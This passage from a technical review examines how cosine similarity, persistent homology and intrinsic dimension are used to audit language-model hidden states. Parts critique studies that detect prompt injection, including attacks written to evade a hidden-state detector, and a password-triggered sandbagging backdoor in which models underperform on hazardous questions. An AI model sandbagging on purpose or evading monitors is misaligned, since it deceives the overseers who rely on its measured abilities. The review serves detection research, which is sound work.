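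A coordinate with a large, constant value raises all cosines without changing which pairs are most similar. One that varies widely between tokens also changes the ranking. To see which was happening, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate and recomputed the cosines. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so a single coordinate had largely determined which tokens counted as similar. The dominant coordinates reacted strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, and deleting them from GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

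The other coordinates still held the information about meaning. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT. Raw cosines can also be too low. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's cosines understate how similar people judge frequent words to be.

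Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models. In nine of the models, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. For those nine, cosine averaged a rank correlation of only 0.324 with the correct similarity labels, and a measure that uses the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values scored 0.053 higher. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's score to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the best alternative's advantage. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%, so the dominant directions are the likely cause of cosine's disadvantage.

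Two of those 19 models matter for the six-degrees experiments. Qwen2.5-1.5B was among the nine, with 14% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.753 between random sentences. The average was 0.018 for all-MiniLM-L6, the small model family Sayeedi used to choose the anchor words. Sayeedi thus picked unrelated words using a model where unrelated texts have cosines near zero, then looked for closeness in a model where those cosines are probably higher.

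### Massive activations

Some hidden states contain a few numbers thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked for them in open models, using 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. In Llama 2 7B they found at most four per text, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. These large values appeared at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

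In one example, the four magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio within the first pair is almost the same as within the last pair, about 1.7, which suggests that the two tokens' hidden states point in nearly the same direction. Their cosine would then be close to 1, although an opening word and a full stop have no meaning in common. In Llama 2 7B this would add only one stray edge to a graph. In other models, including Mistral 7B and Phi-2, massive activations also occur at commas and at words such as "and" and "of", and these tokens could form a separate cluster.

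Sun and colleagues then changed these values while the model was running. Setting four of them to zero cut Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages over many texts had almost no effect. The model depends on the values, but they contain almost no information about the particular text.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge within one layer and then keep a stable direction. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace them to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward network. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the feed-forward contribution to the first token, only in the layers where massive activations arise, eliminated the compression of the whole token cloud that otherwise occurs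 in the middle layers. An auditor who measured that compression without knowing this might mistake the effect of one token for a property of the text.

### Can a cosine be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection using linear recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying a user vector and an item vector entry by entry and adding up the results. Two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the second coordinate of every item by 0.1 and that of every user by 10, all predictions stay the same, but the items become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98.

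Both scalings do equally well under one common training objective, so the cosines are arbitrary. Another objective has a unique solution, but its cosines may not measure similarity well. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that different scalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items.

They prove this only for linear models, though they expect similar problems in deep ones. The argument does not transfer directly to models such as Llama and Qwen, which divide the hidden state by its overall size before each attention or feed-forward step. Stretching one coordinate therefore affects all the others, and the factors of 0.1 and 10 no longer cancel out. A milder problem remains because these models then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. An auditor could reasonably compute cosines before or after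 this multiplication and get different graphs at the same τ. Sayeedi accepts that the right threshold may change with normalisation.

### Corrections and what they destroy

Ethayarajh's correction, the mildest, subtracts the average cosine between random pairs. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does this separately for each model and layer, after finding average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. Subtracting the same number from every cosine doesn't change the order of the pairs, so in a graph it has the same effect as changing the threshold τ.

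Subtracting the mean hidden state removes the shared vector. In the exact example above, every cosine would fall to about −0.004, whether the shared fraction was 80% or 82%. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) applies this correction because random pairs had average cosines of at least 0.74 in every layer of the three models it tested. If the mean comes from the text under study, subtracting it also removes content that all the text's tokens share, such as the topic. A mean over a large, mixed corpus would preserve more of that content.

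Subtracting the mean can backfire when a text contains massive activations. A single value of 2,557 in a 250-token text raises the mean of its coordinate by about 10. Subtracting that mean gives every other token a value near −10 in that coordinate, fifty times the median magnitude, so those tokens acquire a new shared direction. The auditor should leave out the tokens with massive activations before computing the mean.

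Subtracting the mean also does nothing about coordinates that vary too much, which is why it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests. Whitening also rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, but this gives a direction that contains only noise the same weight as the most informative one. In a short text of 250 tokens, the centred hidden states span at most 249 dimensions. If they span all 249, whitening that text alone puts every pair of tokens at the same distance, so the distances no longer show which tokens are similar. Researchers therefore have to estimate the variances from far more tokens than there are coordinates.

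Removing only the strongest directions changes the hidden states less, but it lowered cosine similarity's score by 0.014 in the ten models in Parupudi's study that had no dominant coordinate. Keeping only the strongest directions can be much worse. Holmström and colleagues found layers where two directions accounted for 98% of the variance. A linear classifier could not distinguish ten languages using those two directions, but it identified them with 96 to 99% accuracy using all the others.

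Other corrections change the rule for drawing edges instead of the hidden states. Huang and colleagues keep a fixed share of the most similar pairs, so a coherent paragraph and a random list of words get the same number of edges. Joining each token to its k nearest neighbours also withstands a general rise in cosines. When Holmström and colleagues subtracted the mean, a neighbour-based measure with k = 5 changed by only 0.003 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But this rule has a serious drawback for detecting hallucinations, because an invented name with no close match in the source passage would still get k edges, and the broken path that is supposed to expose it could disappear.

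### Null models for hidden states

A researcher can also leave the cosines uncorrected and measure what values they take when the claimed relationship is absent. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) does this for a related question, whether a layer partly cancels what the previous layer added. The paper compares the contributions of adjacent layers at different tokens, where no such cancelling should occur. These cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so a cut-off of −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean.

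Similarly, a token graph's threshold τ can be set from the cosines between tokens of unrelated texts at the same layer. If these cosines follow a normal distribution, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean lets through about 42 of 31,125 pairs by chance, too few to connect much of the graph. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean lets through about 700, enough to connect nearly all of it. The texts should also match in length. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* found a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder between a programming language's similarity to English and the average length of its code.

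Shuffling the words of a text and running the model again keeps the vocabulary but destroys the sentences. If the anchors stay equally well connected, the paths depend on which words occur, not on what the sentences mean. An untrained network with the same design and random weights shows what the architecture and repeated words produce by themselves, since two occurrences of a word start from the same embedding. Beating this null model is weak evidence, because an untrained network lacks the massive activations that develop in training.

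A stricter null model draws random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real hidden states. Hu used a similar one for input embeddings. It preserves the shared vector, the dominant coordinates and the correlations between coordinates, but has no clusters beyond what these produce. The same points can also be used to check path lengths or the barcodes of persistent homology, which record clusters and loops. If a real text's connectivity falls within the range of 1,000 such random clouds, the connectivity rate adds no information beyond the mean and covariance. Those could still reflect meaning, so this result would be evidence against the graph as a measure of meaning, but wouldn't show that the hidden states lack it.

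### When the shared part carries information

One argument for raw cosines is that anisotropy is part of how the model works. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) supports this by tracing extreme coordinate values in the last layer to a useful tendency to predict frequent words. But a high average cosine doesn't reveal much about a model's quality either way. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the two model families that transferred skills best from English to other languages in Holmström and colleagues' tests, had average cosines of 0.99, and so did OPT-6.7B, which transferred poorly.

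The reply is more convincing for changes between texts. If tokens become more alike when a supplied passage contains the answer, the average cosine could be a real signal of grounding. An auditor would not need a graph to measure it. With every hidden state scaled to length 1 and written as $u_i$, the average over all pairs is

$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{\left|\sum_i u_i\right|^2 - N}{N(N-1)}$$

If this number separates accurate from hallucinated answers as well as connectivity does, the paths add nothing.

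A second test would compare the cosines of related and unrelated word pairs across layers. The researcher should first subtract a corpus mean, because a growing shared vector shrinks the difference between the two groups' raw cosines. Raising the shared fraction from 60% to 80% halves that difference even if the individual parts stay the same. If related pairs draw closer together than unrelated ones after the subtraction, the change reflects meaning. If the rise in cosines disappears for both groups, it came from the shared vector.

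The most direct test would adapt Sun and colleagues' experiment by replacing each token's component along the shared direction with that component's average over many texts, then letting the model continue. If the model's answers stay the same, the component is a fixed offset that carries no information about the text, however much the model depends on it. If the answers get worse, the component carries information that subtracting the mean could remove.

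## Persistent homology of hidden states

A token proximity graph depends heavily on its threshold. Persistent homology removes that choice by building the graph at every threshold and recording where each cluster and loop appears and disappears. It usually uses distance instead of cosine similarity, so points connect as the threshold rises. For hidden states scaled to length 1, a cosine similarity threshold of τ = 0.81 corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.81), or about 0.62.

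### The corners of a square

The most common version of the method uses the Vietoris-Rips filtration. For each distance ε, it draws an edge between any two points that are at most ε apart and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another. Four mutually joined points form a solid tetrahedron, and the same rule applies to larger groups. Increasing ε can add edges and filled shapes but never removes any.

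At ε = 0, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are four separate clusters. Nothing changes until ε reaches 1, when all four sides appear. If we add them one at a time, each of the first three merges two clusters, leaving one. The fourth joins two corners already in the same cluster, so it closes a loop around the empty middle. At ε = √2, or about 1.41, the two diagonals appear. Every set of three corners now forms a filled triangle, so the loop vanishes.

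The barcode has one bar for each of these features:

| Feature | Begins at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four clusters | 0 | 1 |
| The remaining cluster | 0 | never |
| The loop | 1 | 1.41 |

The same way of tracking features works for any point cloud. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) proves that adding one piece either creates a feature of that piece's dimension or ends a feature one dimension lower. An edge therefore either closes a loop or merges two clusters.

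Barcodes are also less fragile than a graph at a fixed threshold, where a change of 0.01 in one cosine can cut a path. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, show that if each distance between two points changes by at most δ, the end of each cluster bar moves by at most δ, and the length of the longest loop bar changes by at most 2δ. The number of loops has no such guarantee, because a tiny shift can create or remove a loop with a very short bar.

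The researcher still has to choose a layer, a distance measure and a number of points. A vector shared by all hidden states cancels out of Euclidean distances, so the offset that inflates cosines does not affect the barcode. But coordinates that vary widely still dominate the distances, and a token with a massive activation lies so far from the others that it produces one very long cluster bar.

A barcode also does not record which points formed a cluster or loop, so it cannot show whether a name in an answer connects to the same name in a source passage. Sayeedi's hallucination test was meant to measure that connection.

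### From bars to numbers

As Jiang and colleagues point out, the finite cluster bars are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the points with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm finds this tree by going through the possible edges from shortest to longest, keeping each edge that joins two separate clusters and skipping the rest. A cluster bar ends at each edge the algorithm keeps, so N points give N − 1 finite bars.

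The average cluster bar thus measures roughly how far apart neighbouring points are, a much simpler quantity than the word "topology" suggests. Loops add information that the tree lacks. For example, four points in a straight line, each one unit from the next, have the same cluster bars as the square but no loop.

Barcodes vary in their number of bars, but most classifiers need a list of fixed length, so Fay and colleagues turn each barcode into 41 numbers. They take five quantities: where the cluster bars end, where the loop bars begin and end, how long the loop bars are, and the ratio of each loop bar's beginning to its end. For each quantity they compute the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles, which gives 35 numbers. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their persistent entropy, each calculated separately for clusters and loops.

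Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total length is spread over the bars. If bar i has length $\ell_i$, then

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}$$

Three bars of equal length give an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10. Bars of lengths 1, 1 and 8 give about 0.64, because one bar accounts for most of the total length.

### Prompt injection in six models

Fay and colleagues applied this method to prompt clouds from six open-weight models of the Phi-3, Mistral and Llama 3 families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from TaskTracker, a test set of more than 62,000 examples that each combine a user's request with a retrieved document. In the poisoned examples, the document contains a second task from a safety benchmark such as HarmBench.

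The researchers worked with samples because a barcode of the full set would take too much computing. At each of five layers, they calculated the 41 features for each of the 64 clean and 64 poisoned samples and dropped any feature that correlated above 0.5 with one they had kept. For Mistral 7B, this left four to nine features per layer. They trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 70% of the samples. It classified the remaining 30% without error at every layer tested in all six models.

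In every model, the cluster bars of poisoned samples lasted longer on average, so the hidden states of poisoned prompts were further apart. Poisoned samples usually had fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. Three of the models show how much the number of loops depended on the layer:

| Layer | Extra loops in clean samples, Llama 3 8B | Extra loops in clean samples, Mistral 7B | Extra loops in clean samples, Phi-3-mini |
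|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 119 | 59 |
| 16 | 18 | 155 | 49 |
| 24 | 80 | 154 | 117 |
| 32 | 192 | 166 | −136 |

The effect reverses in the last layer of Phi-3-mini, and Llama 3 70B showed no consistent direction. Fay and colleagues call the overall pattern "topological compression". The name is confusing because the poisoned hidden states have fewer loops than the clean ones but are more spread out.

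Much of the difference in size could come from this spread alone, since doubling every distance in a cloud doubles the length of every bar without changing the number of loops. In Mistral's last layer, the loops in poisoned samples began 14.7 units later on average and ended 15.1 units later, so they lasted only about 0.3 units longer. The drop in the number of loops needs another explanation. The injected tasks may make the poisoned prompts more varied. A useful control would insert harmless tasks of similar length and variety into the clean documents.

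### What an accuracy of 1.0 means here

The perfect score is for deciding whether a sample of 4,096 prompts is entirely clean or entirely poisoned. This is much easier than classifying one prompt at a time, as the linear classifiers did.

If the average of some measurement differs between clean and poisoned prompts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the best possible cut-off would classify a single prompt correctly about 52% of the time. Averaging the measurement over a sample of 4,096 independent prompts shrinks the random variation by a factor of 64, so a cut-off would then classify 99.9% of samples correctly. A barcode feature such as the average cluster bar benefits similarly, because it averages over thousands of edges. An accuracy of 1.0 for whole samples is therefore compatible with a difference too small to be useful for screening individual prompts.

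The samples also overlap. If half of the 62,000 examples are poisoned, 64 samples of 4,096 use each poisoned prompt more than eight times on average. With a 70/30 split, over 99% of the prompts in a test sample also appear in at least one training sample. The test shows that the classifier recognises new mixtures of prompts it has already seen, but gives little evidence about new prompts. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) use the same 41 features in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, but they state explicitly that overlapping samples are not independent observations, and they average them before any significance test.

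Fay and colleagues also classified smaller samples perfectly in the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, using only 30 samples of 100 prompts per class. An auditor might be able to collect 100 suspicious prompts from one source. But ordinary traffic would contain a few attacks among many harmless requests, and the barcode classifier was tested only on samples that each came from a single class.

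A fairer comparison would give the linear methods the same advantage, such as by averaging the hidden states in each sample and classifying the averages. The barcodes could do only slightly better at most, since the best linear classifier already made almost no errors on single prompts.

Fay and colleagues also tested attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which some participants wrote prompts to evade a detector based on hidden states. They compared these with 100 clean examples that a language model had generated and people had checked. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, the clean cloud had 12 loops and the attack cloud had 4, which they present as evidence that the pattern holds for such attacks. The clean cloud also had 64 cluster bars, while the attack cloud had 50. Since every distinct point starts its own cluster, the attack cloud had fewer distinct points, and that alone would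 tend to reduce the number of loops.

The loops in this test were also short-lived. In the clean cloud, the median distance at which loops began was 69.4 and the median at which they ended was 71.6, about 3% greater. The square's loop, by comparison, ends at a distance 41% greater than the one at which it begins. Points scattered at random in many dimensions also produce short-lived loops, so counting them doesn't establish that hidden states lie on a ring or any other recognisable shape.

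### Looking inside a single prompt

The same paper also includes an analysis that needs only one prompt. It takes two layers of a model and plots each coordinate of the last token's hidden state as a point in the plane, with its value in the earlier layer on the horizontal axis and its value in the later layer on the vertical axis. A model with hidden states of length 4,096 gives 4,096 points. Most lie near the diagonal, because most coordinates change only slightly between neighbouring layers.

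Fay and colleagues did this for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts. In Mistral 7B, the total length of the loop bars was greater for clean prompts until about layer 12, and greater for poisoned ones after that. The switch came at around layer 15 in Llama 3 8B and did not occur in Phi-3-mini. The effect disappeared when the coordinates of the two layers were randomly re-paired, which is good evidence that it depends on how individual coordinates change. However, these results are averages over 1,000 prompts, and the paper gives no error rate for classifying a single prompt this way.

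The researchers suggest that an auditor without labels could find the most informative layers by looking for those where this measure varies most. In Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between that variance and the clean-poisoned difference was 0.93. Part of this correlation is automatic, because in a pool with equal numbers of both classes, the total variance includes a quarter of the squared difference between their averages. If only 1% of prompts were attacks, the variance would include only about 1% of the squared difference, and the method might stop working.

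Another measure, the local dispersion ratio, is based on the direction in which a prompt's 30 nearest neighbours vary most. It is their variance in all other directions divided by their variance in that one. In the middle layers, the ratio tended to be higher than for clean prompts when the model carried out the injected task and lower when it refused. Attacks that the model ignored had ratios similar to those of successful attacks, so an auditor can't use the ratio to tell whether an attack worked. The researchers chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned prompts, which probably exaggerates the effect.

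### Backdoored sandbagging

For the sandbagging experiment, Fay and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to underperform unless a prompt contained a password. They generated 3,347 questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each training question appeared twice, once with the password and the correct answer, and once with no password and a wrong answer. The researchers then compared the models' hidden states on held-out questions with the password (the "elicited" condition) and without it (the "locked" condition).

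The barcode classifier again made no errors. But every elicited prompt contained the password, so a text search could also have separated the two groups perfectly. To show that the barcodes respond to deliberate underperformance, the experiment would need a third group of prompts with another word in place of the password. In a real audit, someone who doesn't know the password would have only locked prompts and no elicited cloud to compare them with.

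The paper doesn't explain how it drew samples of 4,096 hidden states from a set of at most 3,347 questions. Sampling with repetition would make this possible, but repeated points lie at distance zero from each other and would distort the cluster bars.

The pattern also differed from the one for prompt injection. Locked prompts had fewer loops at almost every layer, as the theory of compression predicts. In Llama 3 8B, these loops also appeared at larger distances than those of elicited prompts. In Mistral 7B, they did so only in the first two layers tested, and by the last layer they appeared at a distance 14.6 units smaller. The paper presents its findings as a single signature shared by two very different attacks, but these results support that only for the number of loops.

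Fay and colleagues argue that linear probes "do not explain what distinguishes these representations geometrically", whereas barcodes describe the difference and let researchers compare different kinds of attack. This claim is fair for prompt injection, since greater spread appeared in all six models. But an auditor can measure spread with less computation by averaging the distances between hidden states, so barcodes are justified only if their loops add useful information.

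### Ambiguous questions

Jiang and colleagues use token clouds, which means they can classify a single question. Their aim is to recognise ill-posed questions, such as ambiguous ones or ones that leave out necessary information, before the model starts to answer. They project the hidden states of the question's tokens at one layer to fewer dimensions and compute seven numbers from the barcode:

- Three describe the clusters: the average bar length, the entropy, and the share of total length in the five longest bars.
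- Four describe the loops: their total length and greatest length relative to the width of the cloud, their entropy, and whether there are any loops at all.

The experiments covered eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. AmbigQA, the larger of two datasets, has pairs of clear and ambiguous questions, with 2,370 questions in each test set. CLAMBER has nine categories, one for clear questions and eight for different faults. The main competitor was a classifier that reads seven individual coordinates of the hidden state, and the others asked the model itself whether the question was clear. The measure is macro-F1, which computes the F1 score for each category and averages the results, here over the eight models:

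| Method | AmbigQA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Seven barcode features | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Seven selected coordinates | 75.5% | 36.6% |
| Asking the model, with examples | 54.1% | 35.8% |

The advantage over the selected coordinates is small and inconsistent. On AmbigQA, the coordinates did better in three of the eight models, and by more than five points in Ministral 3 14B. Jiang and colleagues also put the coordinates at a disadvantage by using only seven, to match the number of barcode features. An auditor with access to hidden states could train a linear probe on all the coordinates.

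Question length may explain much of the AmbigQA result. The clear version of a question often adds details, such as a year or a place, so it tends to be longer. A question of 11 tokens has ten finite cluster bars, and the five longest must make up at least half of the total bar length. With 21 tokens, that minimum falls to a quarter. The share held by the five longest bars is therefore a strong clue to question length. The classifier's scores fit this explanation, since they ranged only from 78.0 to 79.3% across eight different models, while those of the selected coordinates ranged from 66.5 to 83.6%. None of the competing methods uses question length, so the obvious next step is to test a classifier that only counts tokens.

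Jiang and colleagues also prove that their features separate clear questions from some kinds of ambiguous ones. The proof assumes that the token clouds of clear questions are compact and that those of ambiguous questions contain separate groups or lasting loops, with differences too large for distortions in the model to hide. These conditions have to be tested on real token clouds, and the heavy overlap between clear and ambiguous questions in the paper's own plots suggests that many don't meet them.

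Finally, the researchers used the features to change the model's behaviour. For each question, they found training questions with similar barcodes, some of which the model had handled well and some badly. They computed the difference between the two groups' average hidden states and added a multiple of it to the hidden states of the new question. On questions that the models had handled badly, this produced an acceptable response, such as a request for clarification, 51% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the competing method.

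Individual results varied widely, with an average of 35% and a standard deviation of 21 points for Qwen3.5-9B on AmbigQA. The competing method changed only seven coordinates and used the same direction for every question, so the improvement could come from altering the whole hidden state or tailoring the change to each question, rather than from topology. Comparing the results with those from training questions chosen by ordinary similarity instead of by barcode would isolate what topology contributes.

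### Fine-tuning seen through barcodes

Malhotra and colleagues asked whether barcodes can track how a model changes during further training. They trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on human preference data from Anthropic, in three versions that rewarded helpfulness, harmlessness or both. At regular intervals, they passed the same 750 prompts through each model and built prompt clouds at five layers.

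The researchers measured change with the Wasserstein distance between successive barcodes, the least total movement of bar ends needed to turn one barcode into the other, with bars allowed to shrink to nothing. Most of the change in the loops came early. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, the first third of training had a larger share of the total movement than it did when they shuffled the checkpoints. In Gemma-3-1B, the change peaked near step 20 for all three goals and in all three repetitions.

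The three training goals moved the barcodes in much the same direction, and harmlessness training generally moved them furthest. Early in training, the goals' effects were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.92). By the end, a few loop features differed by one to two standard deviations between goals.

The starting model mattered more, since entropy of the cluster bars fell in the three base models and rose in Phi-3-mini, which had already had instruction training. Malhotra and colleagues call the fall "compression", a word Fay and colleagues use for a different change in the barcode. An auditor would need reference measurements from the same model to infer what kind of training had caused a drop in entropy.

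The most relevant result for audits is that the three base models refused about 2 to 3% of harmful requests throughout training, while their barcodes changed considerably. An audit of refusals alone would have missed the training. However, the training did show up in a finer measure of behaviour, the change in next-token probabilities. The barcodes changed at the same time as these probabilities or slightly earlier.

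This study also compares the loop measure with simple geometric measures, which much of the field does not do. The cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points all shifted during the early change. They soon returned to their usual levels, but the loop measure stayed elevated, and Malhotra and colleagues interpret this difference as continuing reorganisation. This is some evidence that loops contain additional information. It would be stronger if the researchers could use the loops to predict a specific later change in behaviour that they could not predict from the simpler measures.

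### Following a loop through the layers

A separate barcode for each layer doesn't show whether a loop in one layer is the same as a loop in the next. Suppose layer 1 joins tokens A, B, C and D in a ring, and layer 2 joins C, D, E and F. Each layer has one loop, so the count stays the same even though the loops join different tokens.

Ordinary persistent homology can't compare the two graphs, because it requires each graph to contain the previous one. Zigzag persistence allows edges to disappear as well. It places the union of the two graphs between them:

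$$G_1 \subseteq G_1 \cup G_2 \supseteq G_2$$

In this example, the loop from layer 1 continues into the union and ends there, while the loop from layer 2 begins in the union. The barcode therefore has two short bars. If the ring A–B–C–D had been present in both layers, it would have produced one long bar.

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, use this method to follow how the arrangement of a set of prompts changes from layer to layer. Their measures of how long features last differ between models and between datasets. They also use zigzag persistence to choose which layers to remove from a model, and the results are comparable to those of the best existing methods. This suggests that the measures track something the model depends on, but it isn't evidence that they can detect faults. Since other pruning methods work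 about as well, simpler methods may provide the same information.

### Graphs built from attention

Some of the best results for topological methods in detecting hallucinations come from attention weights instead of hidden states. The nodes of an attention graph are still tokens, but an edge from one token to an earlier one represents how much information the model draws from the earlier position. Researchers don't need to choose a similarity measure, and anisotropy doesn't affect the edges directly. However, outside researchers still can't use this approach on closed models, because providers don't release attention weights either.

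As Sayeedi objects, attention can collect on punctuation. Each token's attention weights must add up to 1, even when a head detects nothing relevant, so the weight still has to go somewhere. If most of every token's weight goes to the first token of the text, a graph of the strongest weights is a star, with no loops and at most two hops between any two tokens, whatever the text is about.

TOHA, a detector described in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), deals with this partly by selecting which attention heads to use. For each head, it measures how far the attention graph of an answer diverges from that of the prompt. It then averages the scores of a small group of heads that consistently separate hallucinated answers from grounded ones. This can exclude heads that attend mainly to punctuation, if their scores don't help separate the two.

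Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, instead average all heads in each layer, keep the strongest weights and apply zigzag persistence to the resulting graphs. They expect accurate text to produce loops that last through many layers and hallucinations to produce many short-lived ones. Their best classifier turns the barcode into a small heat map of where loops begin and end. On FAVA, a set of passages in which people marked hallucinations, they compared it with LLM-Check, which uses simple statistics of the attention weights:

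| Model | AUROC, HalluZig | AUROC, LLM-Check | Hallucinations caught at 5% false alarms, HalluZig | Hallucinations caught at 5% false alarms, LLM-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 27% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 46% | 16% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 36% | 25% |

Some of HalluZig's advantage over LLM-Check probably comes from training on labelled examples, which LLM-Check doesn't use. Samaga and colleagues also copied the LLM-Check figures from an earlier paper instead of running the method on their own test split. Their comparison doesn't include Lookback Lens, the attention-based classifier that did well on RAGognize. Even with an AUROC of 0.83, HalluZig misses more than half of the hallucinations when false alarms are limited to 5% of passages without hallucinations.

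Length could also matter here. In RAGTruth, another of the paper's datasets, a summary counts as hallucinated if it has even one marked error, and a longer summary has more chances to contain one. A longer text also adds tokens, and possibly loops, to the attention graph.

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses Forman-Ricci curvature to look for bottlenecks in attention graphs. In its simplest form, for an unweighted graph, the curvature of an edge is 4 minus the sum of its two endpoints' neighbour counts. An edge in the middle of a chain has curvature 0, while an edge between two tokens with ten neighbours each has curvature −16. Very negative values indicate places where many connections converge.

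Jalilifard and colleagues report that, on two benchmarks, their method consistently outperformed earlier attention-based detectors and methods that compare several answers to the same question. In hallucinated answers, tokens relied too heavily on themselves, spread their attention thinly over earlier tokens, or drew too much information through too few connections. These patterns were clearest in the last layer.

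This answers part of Sayeedi's objection. Attention to uninformative tokens can still help a detector, since it may indicate that the model found nothing relevant in its sources. But a detector may not need topology to use that information. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* trains a neural network directly on attention graphs whose nodes and edges also include data from the hidden states. It proves that this network can reproduce earlier attention-based rules and reports that the network consistently outperforms other leading methods.

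Researchers could help settle what the attention detectors measure by deleting every edge that leads to the first token or to punctuation, then training and testing the detectors again. If the AUROC barely changed, the useful structure would lie among the meaningful words. If it fell sharply, an auditor could try replacing the whole graph with one number, the share of attention that goes to the first token and punctuation.

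## Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point within a cloud of hidden states. It summarizes the cloud in a single number, whereas persistent homology describes the cloud's clusters and loops.

### Dimension, span and vector length

A point on a circle of radius 1 in the plane, such as (0.6, 0.8), is a vector with two entries. The circle's linear span, the smallest flat space through the origin that contains it, is the whole plane, so the span also has two dimensions. But one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on the circle, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1.

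Adding 4,094 zeros to each vector would raise the vector length to 4,096 but leave the span and the intrinsic dimension unchanged. The span can also be far larger than the intrinsic dimension. A curve that keeps turning in new directions may span hundreds of dimensions, even though a single number, the distance along the curve, locates every point on it. Researchers usually measure span with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions with the most variance. They then count how many of these directions, or components, are needed to account for 95% of the variance.

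### An estimate from two neighbours

Elena Facco and colleagues introduced the two-nearest-neighbours estimator in 2017. For each point, it uses only the ratio μ = $r_2/r_1$ ≥ 1, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to the point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

Suppose that the points around a given point are spread evenly in d dimensions. The volume of a ball is then proportional to its radius to the power d. If we know $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. The ratio μ exceeds x when the nearest neighbour lies in the smaller ball of radius $r_2/x$, which fills a fraction $(1/x)^d$ of the larger one. Therefore

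$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first half of the time. In 20 dimensions this happens about once in a million. Taking logarithms gives $P(\ln \mu > t) = e^{-dt}$, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/d. With n points, the estimate is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

If the mean of ln μ is 0.05, the estimated dimension is 1/0.05 = 20, and the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first. A mean of 0.04 would give 25, so small errors in the distances can change the estimate substantially. Even with exact distances, the standard error is roughly d/√n, which for d = 20 is 0.6 with 1,000 points and 2 with 100.

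Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves every ratio unchanged, so the overall spread that lengthened the bars in the prompt-injection study does not affect the estimate. But the estimate does depend on how far away the neighbours are. A circle of ink on paper looks two-dimensional if the neighbours lie within the thickness of the line and one-dimensional if they lie farther apart. Most of the language-model studies below therefore use GRIDE, a generalised version that compares more distant neighbours, such as the second and fourth, or the 32nd and 64th. Researchers look for a range of neighbours over which the estimate is stable.

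### Profiles across layers

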